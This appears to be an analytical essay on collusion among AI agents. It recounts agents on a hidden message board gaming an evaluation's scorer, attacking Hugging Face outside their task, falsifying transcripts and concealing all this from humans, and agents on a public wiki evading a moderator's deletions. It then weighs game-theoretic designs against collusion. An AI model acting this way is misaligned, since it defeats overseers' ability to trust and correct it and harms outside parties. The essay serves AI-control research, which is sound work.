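Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. They could trace 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in those transcripts, so the transcripts probably covered nearly every agent that used the board.

However, OpenAI selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the board or the attack. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts do not cover those that never came across the board.

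The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The model made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They warn that it may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, and they cannot rule out that it misled them on purpose. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

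### Speed, and a mistake that spread

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, an average of one per agent every eight minutes. Within hours, they had worked out how to get the secret answer to any task without exploiting the specified flaw.

The agents could have passed by submitting these answers. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. This mistake spread on the board as readily as the answers had, and hundreds of agents spent the following days looking for ways around the nonexistent check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this work did not improve their scores.

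The agents' speed helped them more in acting before OpenAI responded than in keeping one another in line. OpenAI's security team began investigating on 19 July, eleven days after the board appeared. By then the agents had shared their discoveries, organised several large projects and carried out the attack. In repeated games, speed helps colluders because they can punish a deviation before the deviator benefits, but neither report describes speed working in that way.

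### A board that every agent could read

Any agent that found the board could read all of it. Early on 11 July, an agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within the day. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task but went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking.

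In the earlier example of ten agents deciding whether to refuse a correction, each agent could join more safely after seeing others commit. OpenAI's agents faced less risk. OpenAI was not running its usual monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests, and neither report describes OpenAI removing an agent before 19 July for using the board.

Agents mostly saw each other's reports of their actions, not the actions themselves. In one case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its run, promised to report back and then fell silent. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that it was gone for good and warned everyone not to repeat the test. The volunteer's transcript does end there, but its silence on the board would have looked the same if it had lost interest.

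The volume of posts also made the board hard to read. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox so that others could reach it without adding to the main list, but no other agent used it. Five hours later a second agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others copied it. The folk theorem does not predict which of many possible arrangements a group will reach, and here the outcome seems to have depended partly on which agents happened to notice a suggestion.

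OpenAI could also have read the board, which was on a server it ran. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. The Chilean petrol prices suggest a similar danger, that a log open to everyone helps the agents most if the overseer rarely looks at it.

### Owners, holds and vetoes

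The agents developed rules for sharing work. A file or project could have an owner, and agents could use a "hold" to ask others to pause or a "veto" to block a proposal. One agent became a central organiser and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

Sometimes the rules worked well. One team had agreed that only the owner of a certain file could replace it. When the file disappeared, the owner was not responding, but a teammate had a copy. The teammate weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing, then followed another member's precedent by announcing a countdown and replacing the file when nobody vetoed it. The owner later thanked it.

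A veto could also restrain the group. An agent that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset first asked the other agents on the message board for consent. One of them objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Other holds failed. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that another agent's jobs were blocking a shared queue and that the other agent had ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that obeyed a hold although it believed many others were breaking it and had probably overwhelmed the queue. A third agent found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its hold, and decided to restore the work and post a veto.

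Two of these three failures involved a queue, where each agent gains by not waiting. The teammates with the missing file all wanted it in the same place, so they had little reason to break the rule. Game theory would predict this difference, though three anecdotes are too few to establish a pattern. The reports describe complaints and reversals but no penalty for breaking a hold, so the holds seem to have worked as conventions rather than as agreements backed by threats.

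Speed made some of the rules meaningless. One agent posted a risky proposal, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when nobody answered. Agents read the board only between their other actions, so few could have seen the proposal in time. Another agent paused because it doubted it was allowed to run code on Hugging Face's systems. A different agent posted "GO" with a deadline of six minutes, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

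Such messages were easy to forge, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Within about an hour, agents began using cryptographic signatures, which let readers check whether two messages were signed with the same key. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages that day.

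A signature shows who is making a promise but not whether they will keep it, so signatures provide much less than the code transparency that program equilibrium requires. Signatures could still have helped the agents tell who had broken a rule, which the firms in Green and Porter's model could not do. In practice, the agents mainly wanted to know whose instructions to trust, and at least one acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

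### Help that retaliation cannot explain

Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little time left and persuaded them, sometimes with heavy pressure, to take risks for the group. If the fear of losing future cooperation had held the group together, agents should have become less helpful as their runs neared the end. People in the Bologna experiment, for example, mostly stopped cooperating a few seconds before a known ending.

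Agents volunteered for tests that could reveal how the scorer worked or whether a way of cheating was possible, but that could also make the volunteer fail its own task. The results of some tests arrived only after the volunteer's run had ended, so the other agents couldn't reward it for helping or punish it for refusing.

Many volunteers had little to lose, however. They believed that they had already disqualified themselves by looking at the secret answer. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent has a chance p of passing if it does not volunteer and no chance if it does, and that its test would lead to G more passes among the others on average. If it values another agent's pass at w times its own, it should volunteer when

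wG > p.

An agent that cares only about its own score has a w of 0 and never volunteers if it has any chance of passing. Suppose the test would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each, so that G is 3. An agent with an even chance of passing would volunteer only if its w were above 1/6, while an agent that puts its own chance at 1 per cent would volunteer if its w were above 1/300. Sacrifices by agents that expect to fail therefore show that they care about the others at least slightly, or that they follow instructions, but not that they would give up much.

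Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who retold both reports, argues that some agents clearly believed they were making a sacrifice. He quotes one that was reluctant to throw away its remaining time but decided to run the test anyway. The investigators did not establish whether it did. But the agent also reasoned that its earlier mistake had made its own run less valuable, and another agent had pressed it to honour a commitment, so the examples are closer to small acts of generosity than to heroism.

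At least one agent put its own task first. It had invented a kind of test that revealed information about the scorer, and other agents had risked their runs to try it. When it considered running an ambitious version itself, it estimated that the test would probably add little to what the group knew and might have a more than 20 per cent chance of ruining its result. It removed the test minutes before submitting its answer.

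Everyday sharing does not look like a trade either. An agent could read the whole board without posting anything, and nobody could shut it out for being selfish. Selfish agents would have had good reason to leave the general research to others. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any agents doing this, although agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. Agents rarely offered help explicitly on condition that another agent return it.

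No agent told a human what was happening, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. Their silence is weak evidence that the group could have kept coordinating if informing had been rewarded, because OpenAI had not offered a reward.

### Shared goals, shared models and learned habits

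Much of the cooperation is easy to explain, because the agents had the same goal and one agent's pass did not reduce another's chance of passing. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of tasks cannot be solved through the specified flaw. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An agent stuck on such a task would benefit from any general method of cheating, whichever agent found it.

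The agents' reasons for joining the attack support this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check the results carefully.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
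| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

A common goal explains why agents pooled their research, but not why an agent would risk failing so that others could pass.

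Cooperation may have been easier because most of the agents were copies of one another. About 95 per cent ran on the same internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages so terse that outsiders could barely follow them, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents had similar tasks and ran on the same or similar models. Agents may also have cooperated because they expected copies to choose as they did, as in the experiments on stated similarity. That expectation could justify sharing information while an agent still hoped to learn something in return, but not a final sacrifice by an agent that cared only about its own score, because its copies' help would come too late.

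A habit learned in training fits the sacrifices better. OpenAI trains some agents to work together using an approved tool, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training. Its monitors also found that such communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Dwarkesh Patel suggests this happened because agents using a message board scored better in training, so training reinforced the behaviour. That is plausible, but OpenAI's report does not establish it.

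The history of the boards also suggests that the model itself had a habit of using them. Agents had used an earlier board during training since May. OpenAI happened to erase that board when it rebuilt the server in early July, but agents were writing to each other again within a day of the tests restarting. Cahyono's pairs, by contrast, stopped colluding when he erased both agents' memories. However, the new agents faced the same impossible tasks and still had a way to leave messages, so they might have started a board even without a habit.

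The habit could be one of helping other agents or of obeying them. An agent that wants to help should weigh how much the others would gain, while an obedient one should respond mainly to being asked. Both patterns appear in the transcripts. The volunteers who first tested the scorer had read about the idea, and one called its own contribution altruistic. Many later volunteers acted only after a recruiter approached them, and one reasoned that it should obey the collective. The difference matters to an overseer because an obedient agent might also obey an instruction to stop.

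The shared goal probably explains most of the activity, and a learned habit probably explains much of the help that did not serve an agent's own task. But neither report compares these agents with a model that had no training in teamwork, or with a mixture of unrelated models on the same tasks. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it trained the research model. The agents that drove the incident had unusually large reasoning budgets, which gave them more time to find the board and a longer future to protect, so the effect of a long horizon is also hard to separate from other causes.

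### The German wiki

In late August 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had also been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues described the case in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using about 3,700 names posted about 18,000 messages over six weeks. TechSpot reports that the researchers reconstructed the 18,000 posts, and that their published dataset contains 14,666 edits under 3,103 names.

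OpenAI told Reuters that this activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident. The agents seem to have been doing web research under a time limit, and they left answers to help one another finish in time. An agent that posts an answer after finishing its own work helps only later agents, so this resembles the unrewarded help on the July board. It is unclear from the posts whether agents expected to benefit from the same wiki in later rounds of their own task.

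The agents reacted to interference as a group. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes how a human moderator began deleting their pages in alphabetical order. On 19 June the agents noticed the pattern, warned each other and made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach them last. The moderator was not their overseer and could not penalise them, but this is the closest that either case comes to agents working together to resist a correction. To do it, they only needed to all be able to see the deletions and the warning.

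It is unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. Copies of one model might also have searched in the same way and ended up in the same place, which would let them coordinate before exchanging any messages. Fortune (2026) reports that the researchers later found signs of similar activity on a dozen other websites, from before and after the period they had first described. If these were the same kind of agents, they did not all use one site.

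Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to create their own channels more often as they become more capable. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of other companies' agents improvising message boards, so the behaviour may not be specific to OpenAI's training. The outside researchers could learn little from the wiki about why agents help each other, because they had the posts but not the reasoning behind them. They could not see whether an agent had hesitated, or how many had read the wiki and decided not to post. They also could not be sure how many agents took part, since an agent could use more than one name.

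## Proposed design measures and what they cost

Most remedies in the experiments changed agents' rewards, memories or training. An overseer could also change what agents know about each other, how quickly they can respond and how long they stay together. Researchers have tested few of these measures on AI agents, so the case for them is mostly theoretical, and several could in theory backfire.

### Checks among systems that nobody trusts

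The most ambitious proposal comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which argues that people could safely use superintelligent systems without trusting any of them, by having many systems propose answers and criticise one another's. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later version of the argument, says collusion is easier when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, decide repeatedly, see each other's actions, and have a plan that survives a few defectors. It is also easier when they all know that these conditions hold. Drexler would reverse each condition, and thinks designers often have other reasons to do so. For example, varied critics catch more errors.

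Adding critics helps because one honest report can expose the rest. If each of ten critics has a 20 per cent chance of reporting a bad answer and they decide independently, all ten stay silent about 11 per cent of the time. If they are copies that always decide alike, they stay silent 80 per cent of the time, so ten are no better than one. None of the roughly 1,200 agents that used OpenAI's message board told a human, but most of them were copies with a common goal.

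Drexler also wants each system to treat every problem as a single decision, without a history. That removes the threat of later retaliation, but programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single round, and so can copies that reason about each other. Agents with the same goals don't need threats to cooperate. The measure therefore depends heavily on giving the systems opposed goals, and training may not produce the goals that designers intend.

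A sceptic would add that very capable systems might find a way to cooperate that no designer foresaw. Drexler calls the arguments for inevitable collusion between such systems ill-founded, but neither side has a proof. The sceptic's case is strongest for two similar systems that review each other repeatedly, like A and B, because they meet most of the conditions that help collusion.

Hammond and colleagues found few other proposals for reducing AI collusion, nearly all for markets. One would make sellers choose from more widely spaced prices. For fast systems in general, they suggested enforced pauses, limits on how many agents interact, and control over whether models update at the same time. They meant these measures mainly to prevent runaway feedback, as in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

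Idowu and colleagues sort the measures used against human colluders into five groups: sanctions, leniency, monitoring, market design and governance. Market design and governance cover most of the measures considered here, including delayed feedback, restricted messages, changing identities, rotation and mixed models. They survey possible measures but do not test them.

### Closing code to other agents

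A company can stop A and B from relying on each other's programs without hiding the programs entirely. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, it is enough that each agent could reverse its verdict without changing anything the other can see. Giving each agent an instruction that only it and the company can read would make this possible.

For the barrier to work, the company must also prevent A from giving B evidence about itself that B can check. Hammond and colleagues mention "unravelling" arguments, in which agents disclose private information because others would draw conclusions from their silence. If A can prove that it will pass B's module, allowing A to keep its code private achieves little, because willing colluders will publish their code and treat any agent that doesn't as a likely informant.

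In principle, the company can let overseers inspect an agent's code without revealing it to other agents, by keeping programs, instructions and logs where only its auditors can read them. Hammond and colleagues discuss cryptographic methods that could confirm which model an agent is running while protecting private data. If only the auditor receives the confirmation, the agents learn nothing from it. If the company publishes it, the agents get the assurance that CliqueBot needs. Keeping this information from other agents is harder if the auditor is itself an AI agent that might collude, or if the agents run on a model whose weights anyone can download.

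Copies of one model can predict much of each other's behavior without access to code, because each can work out what it would do in the other's place. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may reason about one another more easily. Access rules cannot prevent these predictions, but giving each copy private instructions can make them less reliable.

Suppose that A accepts the evidential argument for cooperating with copies, and thinks that an ordinary copy would match its choice with probability 0.9. Such a copy would pass A's module with probability 0.9 if A passes and 0.1 if A reports. The company secretly instructs a share h of the agents to report every fault, whatever A does. A pass from B is worth 3 points to A, and reporting earns A 1 point, so A does better by passing if

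3 × (0.9 − 0.1)(1 − h) > 1,

which holds for any h below about 58 per cent. Unless exposed colluders also paid a penalty, the company would have to give the secret instruction to nearly three fifths of its agents.

### Restricting messages and shared information

Agents that can't communicate freely find it harder to agree on a plan or pool their evidence. Competition authorities sometimes restrict firms' announcements for this reason. For example, the European Commission got container shipping companies to stop publishing non-binding plans for future prices, a case Idowu and colleagues describe. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting messages to what the task requires and reporting other agents' actions only as totals, after a delay.

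Such totals can be very effective in large groups. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) studies signals that satisfy differential privacy, meaning that one agent's action can only slightly change the probability of any signal. It proves that agents must then play close to an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that many agents pass each other's modules and learn about one another only from a daily report, with r at 0.1 per day. Mutual passing from tomorrow on is worth about 18 points to each agent, and an agent that reports faults today gains about 0.95 points. If reporting faults lowers the probability of any given daily report by at most 5 per cent, the agent risks at most 5 per cent of its 18 points, or 0.9. That is less than it gains, so the others cannot deter it. More patient agents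 are easier to deter because they value the future more. With r at 0.01, the future is worth almost 200 points, and a change of 1 per cent could be enough to deter an agent.

If A and B shared only totals, each could still work out the other's figure by subtracting its own. *Information exchange in cartels* mentions that Japan's competition authority did not allow the titanium sponge industry to exchange even aggregate figures, because it had only two firms.

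Sugaya and Wolitzky found that hiding information can also help colluders, because it can keep them from seeing when they would gain most by cheating on each other. The company could therefore conceal each agent's verdicts from the others but announce in advance when the credit for reporting a fault will be unusually high.

Agents may find other ways to communicate. Idowu and colleagues warn that they could signal through the timing or order of their actions. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages 26 per cent of the time without an equally capable overseer detecting them. The rate rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An overseer could reword messages before delivering them, but Hammond and colleagues note that watermarks, which are hidden patterns in text, can survive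 rewording surprisingly well.

A restriction can also fail because agents try to help each other. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, studied agents that had to ask a reviewer for any change to a file they did not own. When the reviewer was unavailable, file owners made changes for their peers without review in 58.8 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 95 per cent on another, although the agents had separate tasks and no shared reward. In tasks containing a trap, 43.7 per cent of these favours harmed an absent team, even though a safe alternative always existed. A company that sends all requests through one channel therefore has to keep that channel working.

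### Delay and batching

Delay makes collusion harder for agents that see each other's actions clearly, but patient agents can tolerate long delays. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2010) proves that the folk theorem still holds if players observe each other accurately after a fixed delay, even when the delay differs from pair to pair. In the review case with r at 0.1, a one-day delay would end collusion only if the company also raised the credit for a reported fault above about 2.7 points.

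Pearce and colleagues showed that delay can strengthen collusion when observation is noisy, because evidence builds up before agents react. For example, agents that react within minutes to the feed of completed releases cannot sustain collusion through symmetric plans, but agents that receive a daily summary can. A company that introduced the summary to slow its agents down could therefore cause the collusion it was trying to prevent.

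Another form of batching keeps every verdict secret until all the agents have submitted theirs. Idowu and colleagues cite Klemperer's argument that bidders in open ascending auctions can signal their intentions and punish a defector at once, whereas a sealed bid lets a cartel member win the contract before the others notice. In the review case, sealed verdicts would stop A from basing its verdict on one B had already given. They would do little against agents that can predict each other's verdicts by reading each other's code. Secrecy can also protect a cartel, as it did the bidding ring Kawai and colleagues studied.

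Batching can hinder or help joint resistance. If the company hides refusals until noon, an agent that refuses in the morning cannot encourage others to follow. But at noon every agent learns the number of refusals at the same moment, and this shared information can help them act together. Batching also slows honest work. If a change needs ten reviews in sequence, waiting a day for each verdict adds ten days.

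Shortening the agents' time together is more dependable than delay because, like a higher interest rate, it makes cooperation harder to sustain whether observation is clear or noisy.

### Rotation, changing names and short memory

Regulators often rotate their staff so that nobody gets too close to the firms they oversee. Idowu and colleagues suggest that companies could similarly rotate an agent's partners, its model version and the agents that oversee it.

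Changing partners does less than it seems if agents remember one another. Suppose that A has M possible partners and the company picks one at random for each review. A partner punishes A only if A has reported that partner's module before. By reporting B, A gains 1 point now and loses 2 points each time they meet again. If A expects to take part in n more reviews, it expects to meet B in n/M of them, so passing is at least as good when

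2n/M ≥ 1, that is, when n ≥ M/2.

With 100 possible partners, agents can sustain collusion if each expects at least 50 more reviews, which software might complete in an afternoon. If the agents also share a log, the others can help punish an agent that betrays its partner, which makes collusion even easier.

The company could also have agents review each other in a ring instead of in pairs. In a ring of ten, A reviews B, B reviews C, and so on, with the last agent reviewing A. If each agent sees only the verdict on its own module, retaliation has to pass through the other nine agents before it reaches A. This raises the discount factor needed for collusion from 1/3 to about 0.89. The ring works like a longer lag, so very fast agents could still collude.

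Hiding the agents' identities would make it harder for them to punish a particular partner. Foresight Institute's *Working Group 1*, a workshop session with Lewis Hammond, discussed persistent identity as a factor in how easily agents collude, and turnover among agents as a possible remedy. But the overseer still needs to be able to identify each agent, because penalties and reputations become less effective if an agent can escape its record, a problem that Idowu and colleagues call identity fluidity. A company could give its agents temporary names and keep the list of real identities to itself, although agents might still recognise a partner from its writing or code.

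Rotating agents can make matters worse if they coordinate out of learned habit rather than by agreement, because each move exposes a new partner to the habit. This happened to the newcomers in Cahyono's experiments.

Limiting memory has little effect on simple strategies. In the model used by Keppo and colleagues, a seller keeps its price high if both sellers did so in the previous round, and otherwise competes. A and B could follow the same rule while remembering only one round, so cutting their memory from a hundred rounds to five would not stop them. A limit matters more when observations are noisy, because agents then need many of them to distinguish a deviation from bad luck. The company would also have to find any notes that agents had left in files or code comments. Wiping everything ended collusion in Cahyono's experiments, but it also destroys anything useful the agents have learned.

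### Mixing models

Drexler recommends using different models, as do Idowu and colleagues. Agents built differently may expect different things of each other and fail to settle on the same plan. Idowu and colleagues cite Keppo and colleagues in support, but that study's results are mixed. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning seller kept prices near the competitive level. But when a larger language model faced a smaller one, the smaller model followed the larger one's lead, and prices were 21 per cent above the competitive level, almost as high as with two matching sellers.

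*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested inexpensive models from four companies in markets with four sellers. It scored profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the profit from full collusion. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude scored 79, Gemini 72 and DeepSeek 24. GPT sellers gained nothing from collusion, but they were not competing either, since their prices drifted above the monopoly price.

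Mixed-model markets were not significantly less collusive overall than single-model markets. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, and those that included Claude were less collusive. Only the mixture of all four models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. A company could therefore increase collusion among its reviewers by adding the wrong model.

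Gemini set the highest opening prices but earned the least of the three collusive models when they were mixed, because its rivals charged slightly less. An overseer looking for the agent that profits most from collusion might therefore miss the one that started it.

Diversity can also disrupt cooperation that people want. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones. The two sets of rules require drivers to pull over to opposite sides for an emergency vehicle. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

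### Openness and the cooperation people want

Two agents that negotiate for different companies may both benefit if each can check that the other will keep its promises. Hammond and colleagues list the inability to make credible commitments among the major causes of harmful conflict, and suggest that agents could build trust by reading or simulating one another. They also warn that the same abilities would make threats more credible. An overseer that makes all its agents opaque to one another avoids the dangers but also gives up the benefits.

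Observation helps desirable cooperation for the same reason it helps collusion. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) treats agreements to share security information as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. It shows that a version of the folk theorem applies if everyone sees the same assessment of the players' behaviour, even an imperfect one. Hiding such assessments would make these agreements harder to sustain.

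Choudhury and colleagues consider a strict rule that lets agents change only what their own tasks require. This prevents unreviewed favours, including harmless ones. A looser rule, which the researchers did not test, would allow any favour that passed a safety check, but the check would have to catch every harmful change.

Inspection tools create a similar problem. Suppose the company develops a tool that predicts from a model's internal activity whether it will report a fault. If A can use the tool on B, A can find out whether B would collude without the risk of asking. The company can keep the tool away from A, but if it relies on AI monitors, it has to give them access, and they may run on the same model as A.

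Opacity interferes least with useful work where the agents have little legitimate need to coordinate. The company could let the agents that write a module share their plans and logs, but allow them to contact the module's reviewer only through a recorded channel. A and B each write modules and review the other's, so the company would first have to separate the two roles. The reviewer would also lose some context that could help it find faults.

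Measures like this partly avoid what Idowu and colleagues call the attribution problem, the difficulty of tracing collusion to a particular agent or part of its training. The company doesn't have to identify a culprit to apply a rule to every reviewer. But no single design will work everywhere, and agents may adapt to the rules, so the company would have to keep revising them. Idowu and colleagues also warn that one measure can undermine another. Restrictions on communication will make rewards for informing less effective if they stop agents from reporting collusion, so each agent needs a private way to reach the overseer.
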